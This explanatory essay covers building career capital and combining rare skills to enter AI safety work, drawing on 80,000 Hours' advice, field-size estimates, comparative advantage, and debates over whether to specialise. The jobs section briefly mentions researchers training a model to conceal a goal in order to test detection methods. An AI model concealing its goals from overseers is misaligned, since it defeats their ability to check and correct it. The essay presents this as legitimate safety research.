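# Career Capital and Rare Skill Combinations as a Way into AI Safety Work

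## AI safety work and the advice given to people who want to do it

AI safety work aims to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Some of it is research on AI systems, and the rest resembles work in other fields, such as securing computer networks, drafting legislation, briefing journalists, making grants and running payrolls. People enter the field from other occupations or straight from university, and several organisations exist to advise them on how to get in. Two ideas recur in that advice. The first is to build career capital, which is anything a person accumulates that puts them in a better position to do useful work later. The second is that an unusual mix of skills can make someone the best available person for a problem, even if they are not the best at any one of those skills.

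### The jobs

Technical researchers run experiments on AI models. A team might deliberately train a model to conceal a goal, then check whether its methods detect the goal. Interpretability researchers try to trace which parts of a model's internal arithmetic produce a given answer. Technical researchers spend most of the day writing code or checking code that an AI wrote, waiting for runs to finish, and arguing with colleagues about whether a result is real. Research engineers build the software that the experiments run on, and in small teams the same person often does both jobs. Security specialists try to stop thieves, including foreign governments, from copying the models.

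Policy staff mostly read draft bills, write memos, explain to officials what AI models can and cannot do, and negotiate wording. They work in government, at think tanks and in the policy teams of AI companies, and usually have to live near the government they want to influence.

Advocates and communications staff present the arguments to the public. Grantmakers at foundations read proposals, question applicants and decide which projects to fund. Fieldbuilders run the courses, conferences and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field (a fellowship here is usually a funded placement of some weeks or months, often with a mentor). Operations staff hire people, keep the accounts and find offices. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, listed nine AI-focused paths in September 2026. They cover most of these jobs and add some narrower ones: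 expertise in AI hardware, work on AI safety and governance related to China, and "macrostrategy", which is research into the largest questions about how the arrival of advanced AI might go.

### How many people do this, and who employs them

Nobody keeps a register of people working in AI safety, so the size of the field has to be estimated. The most detailed estimate, from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Its author listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess at each organisation's headcount. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, and the increase since then reflects both real growth and a longer list of organisations.

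The figure is probably too low. It leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, and readers objected that the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked small. One reader noticed that each update had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true technical count might be 50 to 100% higher than the current estimate. The author replied that a change in the model explained part of those revisions, which makes the upper end less likely.

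Safety staff are hardest to count at AI companies. In March, Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that four companies had about 373 full-time staff focused on making AI safe, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The numbers varied widely, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Most other AI safety jobs are at nonprofit research groups, universities, think tanks, foundations and government bodies.

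The author's fitted growth rates were 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. Another year of growth at those rates would bring the 2025 count to nearly 1,400 people in 2026, or between 2,000 and 2,800 if the whole count is short by the margin the reader suggested. That fits the less precise estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* of "a few thousand" people working full time on the risks. By comparison, the UK's official statisticians estimated that "green jobs" in that country alone amounted to about 690,900 full-time equivalents in 2023.

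80,000 Hours describes most of the open positions as non-technical, while the 2025 count shows a small technical majority. Both could be right, since open jobs may differ from those already filled. The count also sorts people by employer, so an accountant at an interpretability lab may well be counted as technical.

### Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours

Much of the career advice in this field comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They aim to count everyone's interests impartially, including those of future generations. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit cofounded by Benjamin Todd, applies this outlook to careers and is named after roughly the number of working hours in one. It offers articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, and its mailing list has more than 500,000 subscribers.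 It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people about many other causes. In April 2025 it announced a greater focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It kept its older material online but more or less stopped researching careers unrelated to AI. In May 2026 Todd published a book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. Todd said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that the book aims to give general frameworks anyone can use, whatever cause they favour, and that his own views on AI are a fairly small part of it.

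The source of this advice has critics. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become entangled with the AI companies and are too willing to let AI take over from humanity. This matters for career advice because some of the jobs on offer are at those companies. 80,000 Hours treats whether to work there as an open question. Some of the people it has in mind think nobody should work at the leading AI companies, while others want people who are worried about AI inside even the most reckless of them.

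The practical advice is much less contentious. Qureshi, the podcast's host, summarised Todd's plan for changing career within months. It starts with a short reading list and an introductory course. The newcomer then picks a broad direction (operations, communications and policy, or technical research), asks people at target organisations what would make them the best candidate in three months, applies widely, and produces one real piece of work to show. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) presents tips collected in September, largely from one-to-one talks at a conference in Oxford, and sums them up with one person's suggestion: "Do things. Ideally with other people." This is because newcomers have to correct mistaken views quickly, and other people are good at correcting them. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, concedes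 that none of this is an option for most readers, then turns to what people can do without leaving their jobs.

All of this advice rests on practitioners' judgement and examples of careers that went well. Todd's book, for instance, describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and came to head the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her story illustrates how far a person can move from their original field, but it gives no indication of how many others tried a similar route and failed.

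### Leverage and the next candidate

Leverage is how much a person's work changes the outcome per hour spent, compared with what would have happened without them. A research manager who makes each of six researchers a fifth more productive adds 1.2 researchers' worth of work, provided nobody else would have managed them equally well. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* defines leverage slightly differently, as the value of the resources a person can direct at a problem, whether money, other people's efforts or their own labour. That is easier to estimate because it leaves out the comparison with what would have happened anyway, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

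In its early days 80,000 Hours put great weight on comparing what a worker achieves with what would have happened if someone else had taken the job. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but another surgeon would otherwise have filled the post, so the true difference is smaller. Some people concluded that a job at a good charity achieves almost nothing, since somebody else would do it, and others that a harmful job does no harm. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd rejected both conclusions for most circumstances and apologised for presenting the idea too simply, which may have put people off useful jobs. One can conclude from the argument that the difference is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. An employer who loses its first choice may fail to hire anyone at that salary, or the first choice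 may be much better than the second. The runner-up also does other work instead, which may be just as useful.

A small gap in skill between applicants can mean a small gap in results or a very large one, depending on the job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives an example from fundraising. If a fundraiser brings in $1 million and the next-best applicant would have brought in $800,000, hiring the better one adds $200,000. But if the job depends on a single donor deciding whether to give $1 million, a slightly more persuasive fundraiser may account for the entire sum.

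Some posts also have no other candidate ready to fill them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has around 30 useful projects it could take on but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, according to Qureshi. A capable extra person there would mostly do work that otherwise would not get done.

### Comparative advantage

So far we have compared two people competing for one job, whereas comparative advantage is about how a group should divide several jobs. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than the others would, even if they aren't the best at it. 80,000 Hours, in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two tasks. The numbers are units of good done.

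| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for two people, Carlie and Dave should both do it, for a total of 11. Suppose instead that a second person adds nothing to either task. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. The other way round, it is 4 + 2 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than at outreach. Moving from outreach to research lowers his output by 3 units, and it would lower Carlie's by 5.

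The result depends on the two of them coordinating. If Dave is going into outreach regardless, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and 2 units by doing research, so she should do research. 80,000 Hours concludes that comparative advantage matters when roles fill up or depend on one another, when people adjust to each other's choices, and when a community's skills poorly match the skills it needs. It thinks these conditions all hold, at least to some degree, for effective altruists. For example, they include an unusual number of promising philosophers, so the bar for a philosophy job is very high even though the work is useful.

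People find it hard to apply comparative advantage to themselves. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, written from the hiring side at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes candidates who reason that they should stay in their jobs because they are the world's best at tuning their employer's obscure database. This reasoning ignores demand, since the world may need a middling graphic designer at one organisation more than it needs a superb database tuner at another. Applicants also rarely know who else is applying, which they would need to know to work out their comparative advantage. The post concludes that the theory misleads job-seekers more often than it helps them, and that they should apply and let the employer compare candidates. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, suggesting that people start from the role in which they would do most good if nobody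 coordinated, then adjust for whatever hiring managers can tell them about the other candidates.

Impact is heavy-tailed when a few people or jobs account for a large share of the total, so the average is well above what a typical one achieves. Getting into one of the few best roles then matters far more than doing somewhat better in an ordinary one. Todd (2021), in *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, argues that some of a reader's career options probably do over 100 times as much good as others. The argument combines estimates of how much options differ in the problem they address, the contribution the job allows, and how well the work suits the person. It is not based on measurements of what people went on to achieve, and the gap between two options that address the same problem could be far smaller.

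### An engineer with a choice

A machine-learning engineer with five years' experience who wants to move into AI safety might be choosing between research and a policy fellowship. In research, the engineer would start as a research engineer and work towards leading projects. The fellowship would mean spending some months learning how government works while advising people who have never trained a model. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added one such programme in November, the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy.

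For the research job, the next candidate is probably another strong engineer, and the difference between the two may be slight. Among applicants for the fellowship, the engineer's technical knowledge may be rare, but many of the others will write a better memo and know how a bill becomes law. Choosing between the two also requires some idea of which skills each employer lacks. A software engineer who commented on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* had little success applying for engineering jobs in effective altruism, where engineers are plentiful, but kept winning small prizes in its writing contests and began to wonder whether there were better opportunities outside engineering. A few small prizes are weak evidence about a career, and the machine-learning engineer can get better evidence fairly easily by applying for both positions and asking whoever makes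 an offer how close the runner-up was.

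## What career capital is and whether it can be measured

The engineer's choice will also affect which jobs they can get next. Research would bring better experimental skills and a reputation among researchers. The fellowship would bring contacts in government and an understanding of how officials make decisions. These gains are career capital. Careers advisers often recommend one job over another because the first builds more career capital. They talk about it as a quantity, but nobody has found a good way to measure it.

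### From rare skills to doing good

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, popularised the term in *So Good They Can't Ignore You* (2012), which argues against choosing a career by following one's passion. Derek Sivers summarises the argument in his published notes on the book. Great jobs offer creativity, impact and control, and most jobs offer little of these. By supply and demand, anyone who wants a great job has to offer rare and valuable skills in return, and these skills are career capital. People build it by getting better at their work and then use it, for instance to ask for more freedom once their employer would hate to lose them.

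Newport applies the definition strictly. In a Chicago Booth podcast interview about *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, he described career capital as the sum of a person's rare and valuable skills, and treated their market value as the key question. The interviewer, Anita Brick, brought up a man with about ten years in IT who wanted to become an equity analyst and had invested his own money since he was young. Newport thought the switch was a bad move because running a successful personal portfolio gives someone little career capital and the man would start again at the bottom. The man eventually joined the IT side of an investment firm, which Newport approved of because it used the man's existing skills in a new setting.

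The book relies heavily on stories. One marketing executive, Lisa Feuer, left to open a yoga studio after a month's training and ended up queuing for food stamps. Another, Joe Duffy, became so good at designing logos that he could choose his projects and later start his own firm. *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport* acknowledges that these stories don't prove the theory, since nobody knows how Feuer would have fared if she had stayed in marketing.

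The phrase "career capital" predates Newport's use of it. An LSE blog post on changing roles traces it to academic research on careers, in which DeFillippi and Arthur distinguished "knowing why", "knowing how" and "knowing whom" (roughly motivation, skill and contacts) in 1994. Later users have widened Newport's definition. Young, who teaches a course with Newport, counts credentials, reputation, contacts and assets as well as skills, although the course concentrates on skills.

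80,000 Hours, which was using the term by 2014, shifted its focus to impact. EA Forum's *Career capital*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, defines career capital as the stock of resources that increase the future impact of a person's career. Newport treats impact as one of several things that skills can bring, alongside autonomy and creative work. The idea became popular among effective altruists. In their 2020 survey, about twice as many people put career capital first as put immediate impact first.

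Career capital is harder to measure when it is judged by the good a person will do. In Newport's version, it has a rough price because employers bid for skills, but nobody bids in the same way for doing good. For example, detailed knowledge of how inspectors verify arms treaties is worth little to most employers, but it might be worth a great deal to a team designing an international agreement on AI chips.

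### Human capital and Bourdieu's forms of capital

Career capital resembles the much older economic idea of human capital, the knowledge and skill that make a worker more productive. Economists usually value human capital by the extra earnings it brings. Career capital also includes savings and friendships, which don't in themselves make anyone better at a job. It also need not raise earnings, because a person may use it to get a useful job that pays less.

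The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought the economists' version was too narrow for other reasons. In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), he criticised the economist Gary Becker for counting only monetary costs and profits, and human capital theory generally for overlooking what children absorb at home. He wanted to explain why children's success at school differs by social class. In his scheme, economic capital converts directly into money, and social capital consists of connections and the obligations that go with them. Cultural capital can be a lasting disposition of mind and body, an object such as a book or an instrument, or an educational qualification.

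Most of what 80,000 Hours calls career capital fits Bourdieu's scheme, with savings as economic capital, connections as social capital, and skills and credentials as cultural capital. But he was describing how families pass on advantage, often without noticing, not advising people on what to acquire. He also stressed that scarcity gives cultural capital much of its value. Someone who can read, for example, has an advantage where few others can. Likewise, some career capital helps a person only by placing them ahead of other applicants. If every applicant for a policy job acquires the same master's degree, none of them is closer to getting the job, and the field gains only what the degree taught them.

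### The five components

80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How to get good at something useful*, divides career capital into five components and suggests questions to ask about a prospective job.

| Component | Questions about the job |
|---|---|
| Skills and knowledge | What would you learn, and how useful would it be now and later? |
| Connections | Whom would you meet, and could they become collaborators, friends, mentors or links to new fields? |
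| Credentials | What might you achieve that would convince the people you want to work with later? |
| Character | Would the colleagues and incentives make you a better or worse person? |
| Runway | How much could you save, given the salary and the cost of living that goes with the job? |

Credentials include anything that lets other people check a skill, so a good reference or public code can serve the same purpose as a degree. Credentials can also exaggerate differences between people. In Bourdieu's example, a competitive examination turns a tiny gap between the last candidate to pass and the first to fail into a lasting difference in status.

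80,000 Hours' older article *Career capital* listed only skills, connections, credentials and financial resources. The guide adds character because people need integrity and judgement to earn trust and avoid doing harm. Character fits awkwardly with the other items because it affects what a person will do with them. An AI company that pays its staff partly in shares may give an employee excellent skills and enough savings to live on for several years, but also a financial reason to think well of the company.

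Runway is the only component with an obvious unit. Someone with $60,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month can last 15 months without income, or 24 months if they can live comfortably on $2,500.

### How output changes with age

The main argument for building career capital early is that people become much better at their work over their careers. 80,000 Hours thinks that most people's productivity peaks between 40 and 50, and that output rises by a factor of two to five as people advance in a career. People rarely achieve much in their first jobs, so they give up little by choosing those jobs for what they will learn, and they have decades left to use it. But the argument holds only if the rise comes mostly from the career capital people accumulate, and if some early jobs add much more of it than others.

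The guide gives these rough ages of peak output:

| Field | Age |
|---|---|
| Theoretical physics, lyric poetry, pure mathematics | Around 30 |
| Psychology, chemistry | Around 40 |
| Novel writing, history, philosophy, medicine | Around 50 |
| Business (average age of S&P 500 chief executives) | 55 |
| Politics (average age of first-term US presidents) | 55 |

The last two rows show when people hold a powerful position, not when they do their best work. Boards and voters may prefer older candidates. The figures for science and the arts reflect output more closely. They draw largely on a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found early peaks followed by steep declines in fields such as pure mathematics, and late peaks with little decline in fields such as history.

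For workers in general, 80,000 Hours relies on pay data. It quotes a study in which average earnings rose by about 127% between ages 25 and 55 and peaked at around 50. The older article quotes the same passage from a 2015 working paper. The published version, *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal About Lifecycle Earnings* (Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues, 2021), puts the average rise at 150%. It uses Social Security records from 1978 to 2013 for a tenth of American men and reports similar patterns for women.

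The typical man's earnings in that study grew much less than the average suggests. When Guvenen and colleagues ranked men by lifetime earnings, those in the middle earned about 60% more at 55 than at 25. Over the same ages, earnings grew 4.8-fold at the 95th percentile and almost 28-fold in the top 1%, but fell in the bottom fifth. Between 45 and 55, earnings fell for the bottom 80%. Some of this decline comes from men who worked shorter hours or stopped working, because the averages include men with no earnings.

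80,000 Hours also cites a US government survey that followed people from 1978 to 2022 and suggests a similar figure for ordinary workers. Annual earnings growth was about 3.3% at ages 25 to 34, 1.9% at 35 to 44, and 0.1% at 45 to 54. Compounded over the thirty years, those rates give a rise of about 69%. Most of the growth comes early, which supports the advice to invest in one's twenties.

If impact is as heavy-tailed as Todd argues, a movement that wants the largest total should care about the average rather than the middle of the range. But a 22-year-old deciding how long to train doesn't know whether they will be one of the few who improve enormously. They can't find out from the ranking by lifetime earnings, because fast growth is part of what puts a man near the top.

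### Does pay track output?

The earnings figures are evidence about productivity only if people earn more because they produce more. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. questioned that assumption in *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?* (2022), an essay for a contest to find weaknesses in effective altruist ideas. They suggest that social hierarchy or precedent may explain as much of the rise in earnings as growing competence does.

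Workers can also earn more without learning anything, for example by moving to a better-paying employer. *Anatomy of Lifetime Earnings Inequality* (Ozkan, Song and Karahan, 2023) treats learning on the job and such moves up the "job ladder" as separate sources of wage growth.

Degrees raise the same problem. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30%, while each of the first three years adds about 6%. Students presumably don't learn five times as much in their last year, so employers seem to be paying largely for the diploma, although people who drop out may also differ from those who finish. A diploma is still career capital, which may be a good reason to get one. But if employers are paying largely for the diploma, a graduate's higher salary overstates how much more useful work the graduate can do.

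The measures of scientific output avoid this objection, but the ages they give vary a lot by field. Adekoya and colleagues complained that 80,000 Hours had left this variation out of the main text of its older article, and the current guide lists the ages by field. The ages also shift over time. On average, Nobel laureates were six years older when they did their prize-winning work at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

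It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from deliberate effort. In decades of studying expert performance, the psychologist Anders Ericsson found no convincing case of extraordinary ability without long and intense practice. However, a 2014 meta-analysis found that deliberate practice explained only a small part of the differences in performance in education and the professions. Ericsson replied that few people in those fields practise deliberately. If he is right, most people could improve more than they do, but only in jobs that give them clear feedback and push them to get better.

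None of these figures comes from AI safety, where careers may well develop faster. 80,000 Hours notes that people can reach the forefront of a brand-new field more quickly because there is little existing expertise to learn. Ages 40 to 50 are therefore a doubtful estimate of when an AI safety researcher will peak, though they may fit someone who hopes to run a large organisation or government department.

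### The missing unit

Even if people do become much more productive, career capital may not be a single quantity that a person can have more or less of. Adekoya and colleagues point out that each mix of skills, contacts, credentials and savings gives a person some chance of getting each of a particular set of jobs. Career capital could be measured by counting those jobs, or by weighting them by how much good they do or how safe they are. Adekoya and colleagues find no satisfactory measure and invite readers to suggest one.

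Money doesn't have this problem because people can exchange it for almost anything. Career capital is much harder to exchange. Savings can pay for six months of study, and skill attracts useful contacts, but a reputation among interpretability researchers won't get anyone elected. Bourdieu thought that converting one form of capital into another always takes effort and often risks a loss. For example, a person may spend years doing favours for colleagues and find that nobody returns them. The LSE post, based on interviews with 36 leaders at a multinational company, suggests that people can also need up to 18 months to readjust after changing roles.

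Bourdieu proposed labour time as a common measure of different forms of capital, counting both the time someone spent acquiring one form and the time needed to convert it into another. This measures effort tolerably well, but it is a poor guide to usefulness. By labour time, Lauren Kuhns gained far more from her psychology PhD than Daniel Ziegler did from six weeks of studying reinforcement learning with a housemate. Yet Kuhns, whose story appears in the 80,000 Hours guide, found after finishing the PhD that it did little to help her get the jobs that interested her. Ziegler, who could already code, began by asking the AI researcher Dario Amodei how best to get into technical safety research. He then read 20 to 30 key papers, practised the main algorithms, and got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team.

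Newport (2017), in *Lesson 1 Capital Trumps Courage*, takes a more modest approach. Readers list every skill in which they are past the beginner stage, write down what a 10 and perhaps a 5 would mean in practice, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. The scores are not added up, so there is no need to decide how many points of public speaking equal a point of programming. The list can help someone set a specific goal, such as going from 3 to 5, or notice that their job doesn't use their best skill. But the scores are self-assessed and hard to compare between people.

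The lack of a unit for measuring career capital matters more in some fields than in others. Newport distinguishes "winner-take-all" markets, where only one kind of skill counts, from "auction" markets, where each person can offer a different mix of skills. Stand-up comedy is winner-take-all, so a single ranking of comedians makes some sense. Most AI safety jobs look more like auction markets, especially in policy and operations, where an employer may have to choose between a lawyer, a former civil servant and an engineer.

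### Comparing two jobs

People can often choose between jobs without a unit for career capital, because they only need to know how the jobs differ. Almost any reasonable job builds some career capital, so the comparison depends on how much more one builds than the other. Adekoya and colleagues illustrate this with three options. A is better than B because it does more good straight away and builds the same career capital. A is also better than C because it builds more career capital and does the same good now. If A is unavailable, the choice is harder, since B builds more career capital and C does more good now. Someone choosing between them has to decide how much future good the extra career capital will produce.

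The engineer's choice is also difficult, because research builds some components faster and the fellowship builds others. The engineer could ask where each job is likely to lead instead of scoring the components. Suppose the engineer has two later roles in mind and estimates the chance of reaching each. The figures here are invented.

| | Leading a research project | Advising a government on AI |
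|---|---|---|
| After the research job | 25% | 5% |
| After the fellowship | 10% | 30% |

Let R be the good the engineer would do by leading a project, and P the good they would do as an adviser. On average, the research job then leads to 0.25R + 0.05P of later good, and the fellowship to 0.10R + 0.30P. The research job leads to more good if 0.15R is greater than 0.25P, which means that leading a project would have to do more than about 1.7 times as much good as advising. The engineer can compare the two options this way without deciding how much a friend in a ministry is worth compared with a published paper.

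This replaces one hard question with several more concrete ones. The engineer still has to judge how much good each role would do, and the percentages are guesses. They also leave out any future job that isn't on the list, and how well the engineer would do the jobs that are. Since an unlisted job may come up, the engineer has one reason to want some transferable career capital. The comparison covers only the good done later, so the engineer must also weigh it against what each job achieves now, allowing for AI timelines and the risk of value drift.

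Adekoya and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate these things precisely, but defend career capital as a conceptual tool that gets people to think seriously about where each option leads. They recommend learning as much as possible about particular jobs, for instance by interviewing people who do them. They also cite Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggests taking a junior role before going to graduate school. For the engineer, talking to a few former fellows about the jobs they got afterward would be an easy way to improve the guess of 30%.

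## General or specialised career capital

Transferable career capital, such as management skill, savings or a well-known employer on a CV, is useful in many kinds of work. Specialist career capital, such as contacts among the officials who write AI policy, is useful in a narrow range of jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a list of the organisation's errors up to early 2023, calls these "flexible" and "narrow" career capital. The difference is one of degree, and most jobs build some of each.

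Transferable capital keeps options open, while specialist capital gets people into particular roles, including most of those that 80,000 Hours thinks are most valuable. Suppose a graduate is aiming at AI policy, and p is the chance that this will still look like the right aim in five years. To use invented numbers, suppose specialist capital will be worth 10 units of good if the aim holds and 2 if it doesn't, while transferable capital will be worth 5 either way. Specialising is then better on average if 10p + 2(1 − p) > 5, which means p has to be above 37.5%. If the specialist capital would still be worth 4 after a change of plan, p only has to be above about 17%. People who disagree about specialising mostly disagree about how likely the aim is to hold and how much the specialist capital would be worth if it didn't.

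### The reversal on management consulting

80,000 Hours used to be fairly keen on management consulting, in which firms such as McKinsey advise companies and governments. The article on career capital in its early career guide prominently featured consulting and other prestigious corporate jobs, which 80,000 Hours said were often better for career capital than typical nonprofit jobs. Consulting and technology entrepreneurship also topped a ranking of careers on its website.

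Readers took this advice further than 80,000 Hours intended. Many of the people it advised came to see consulting as the best way to start a career, and stopped looking for alternatives once they had an offer. Some already had doctorates from top programmes in relevant fields and still thought they needed a few years of consulting first.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours argued against this view. It still thought a top consulting firm was better for career capital than the average nonprofit. But it estimated that someone who could get an offer from such a firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better through a wider search, such as a research assistant job at a top think tank, a graduate degree in machine learning or economics, or a job at a promising startup. It tested this by comparing consulting, which it considered the best of the prestigious corporate jobs, with the recommended first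 step that people often considered worst for career capital, a job at a good nonprofit working on a pressing problem.

| | Consulting | Good nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Able colleagues and a large alumni network, mostly in business | People who know the problem and may become collaborators or mentors |
| Knowledge | Large companies in more or less arbitrary industries | The problem itself |
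| Skills | Communication, problem-solving and professional habits, with better formal training | Earlier chances to manage people, and practice at running a small organisation |
| Credentials | A famous name that suggests general competence | Evidence of relevant skill and motivation, but little to show if the work goes badly |
| Runway | High pay, though people often save less than they hoped | Lower pay |

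80,000 Hours concluded that consulting was clearly better only for building financial runway. Consultants it knew had learned about sewage companies and the IT systems of Japanese banks. Their operations experience came from streamlining large organisations, so it was a poor fit for the nonprofits 80,000 Hours recommended, most of which had fewer than 50 staff. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and they depend on a person's career goals. Experience of large organisations is an advantage for someone who wants to run a large government department.

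80,000 Hours gave five reasons for changing its mind:

- The careers it favoured had shifted towards policy and research jobs in niche areas, and corporate jobs are not the best way into these.
- It had become less keen on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary.
- It put less value on flexibility, partly because it was more confident about which problems were most pressing and partly because other jobs turned out to offer good fallbacks too.
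- It had watched more careers play out, and corporate jobs had not sped people up as much as it expected.
- It had come to think that people learn most from trying the careers that could do the most good in the long run, and for most of its readers consulting isn't one of them.

Of 80,000 Hours' reasons, only the careers it had watched are evidence of how consulting works out for the people who try it. The others mostly follow from its views about which work is worth doing, so they are less persuasive to anyone who doesn't share them. 80,000 Hours accepted this, and thought consulting was a better choice for people who wanted to work on global health, where specialised knowledge matters less and money matters more.

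80,000 Hours looked at the careers of people it had advised over about seven years. Some had taken prestigious corporate jobs and later come back to work on pressing problems. In most cases they did not seem to have gained more useful skills or reached more senior positions than people who had worked on such problems throughout. 80,000 Hours claimed only that they had no clear advantage, not that they were worse off. The comparison was not controlled, since people chose their own jobs, and those who chose consulting may have been less sure of what they wanted. It also left out anyone who went into consulting and never came back, either because they lost interest in doing good or because they found a way to do it from there.

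Lewis Bollard spent a year at the consulting firm Bain and later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. He thought he had mainly learned about particular business sectors at Bain. But he also described the job as a way to put off full-time animal advocacy, so he may not have been trying to get much out of it.

80,000 Hours also had reason to doubt its own account of its advisees' careers. In 2019, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its largest funder, questioned some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its greatest successes. Several gave the organisation much less credit than it had given itself, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Its estimates of how much it had sped people up also failed to account properly for the career capital they would have gained in the meantime.

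80,000 Hours lists its promotion of corporate jobs among its mistakes. It put too much emphasis on flexibility, and it publicised the memorable idea that consulting could do more good than nonprofit work without realising how hard that idea would be to correct. It was also slow to clarify its advice. At the end of 2017 it planned a clarifying article for January 2018, but by the end of 2018 it had published neither of the two it drafted. It added a warning to the old article about a year later than it thinks it should have.

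### Ngo and Hutchinson

While 80,000 Hours was turning away from consulting, others worried that effective altruists were specialising too early. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few working years building career capital, and that too many new graduates were seeking jobs at effective altruist organisations instead.

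Ngo said that his argument relies on two assumptions. One is that the most important skills transfer well, so that someone who has led one team can lead most others. The other is that people do much less good in their first few years of work than later. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become worth the supervision they need, but called the guess very uninformed. If both assumptions hold, graduates lose little by starting elsewhere, and gain better mentors and more senior contacts. Ngo thought that someone who returned to direct work after building expertise might plausibly be over ten times as valuable as they would have been as a new graduate, though he was very uncertain about this too.

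He was also worried about the movement as a whole. Politics had recently become a recommended career, but people who might have gone into it a few years earlier could by then have moved to something else. Explicit advice was only part of the cause. Younger members also admired the people who gave out advice and money, who mostly worked at effective altruist organisations, and wanted to join them. In the discussion that followed, Ngo said that the movement had "overfit" to the jobs it thought important at the time. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

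Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours replied that she agreed with much of this, including that people should think about their impact over decades and that most of the best jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. But she thought career capital was most useful when it was relevant to one of the careers 80,000 Hours prioritised. Her example was Jason Matheny, whom Ngo had cited to show that contacts and credentials matter as much as skills. Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, and Hutchinson pointed out that his contacts and credentials were in national security, intelligence and emerging technology. She argued that he would have built an impressive network at McKinsey or in corporate law, but couldn't have founded CSET. She suggested asking which of two jobs would leave a person further along in a priority career in five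 to ten years. In 80,000 Hours' experience, this was more often the narrower job.

Ngo answered that they disagreed less than it seemed. He placed consulting at one extreme and going straight to an effective altruist organisation at the other, and he was arguing only against the second. He agreed that a top think tank was an excellent first job, and a later version of his essay replaces McKinsey with a think tank in one example. But few such jobs exist and new graduates struggle to get them, so most face a harder choice between breadth and relevance. He thought that if the movement had deferred more to ordinary career advice five years earlier, it would have had more people in politics and fewer graduates who had tried and failed to get jobs at its own organisations. He had no strong view on whether those benefits would have outweighed the costs.

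The exchange mixes the question of whether to specialise with the separate question of whether to work inside the effective altruism movement. Matheny's career supports Hutchinson on the first and Ngo on the second, since Matheny specialised but built his reputation in government, not in the movement. 80,000 Hours later conceded part of Ngo's point when it listed among its 2019 mistakes that it hadn't made clear enough how many high-impact jobs are outside the movement's organisations.

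Later events have favoured 80,000 Hours' advice to specialise. Machine learning, AI policy and expertise on China were all on its list in 2019, and all are still in demand for AI safety work. But this is only one success, and people who took its advice to specialise in some other cause lost much of the organisation's support when it turned towards AGI in 2025.

Specialising is less risky if the speciality has good fallbacks. In 2017, 80,000 Hours encouraged some people to aim for AI safety research. Early the next year, experts told it that the bar was higher than it had thought, and that candidates should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. It later settled on the top ten, without much confidence. Most of the people it had encouraged were studying machine learning, which also prepares them for AI policy and well-paid engineering jobs, so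 the bad advice probably did them less harm than it would have done to people studying a much narrower subject.

### Choosing by aptitude

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky recommended that people choose careers by starting from aptitudes, meaning kinds of work they could become very good at, whereas 80,000 Hours tended to describe paths to particular roles on particular problems. His examples included building and running organisations, working within political institutions, doing research on open-ended questions, and explaining existing ideas to new audiences. A person can develop any of these aptitudes in many jobs, including ones unrelated to effective altruism, and later apply it to whichever problem needs it.

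An aptitude is narrower than the general polish that consulting provides, but it doesn't commit anyone to working on AI or any other problem. Karnofsky also thought people could tell fairly easily whether they were making progress with an aptitude. Whether an AI policy job is available in a given year depends a lot on luck, so a rejection is weak evidence about the applicant. But a writer can publish something and see whether anyone reads it.

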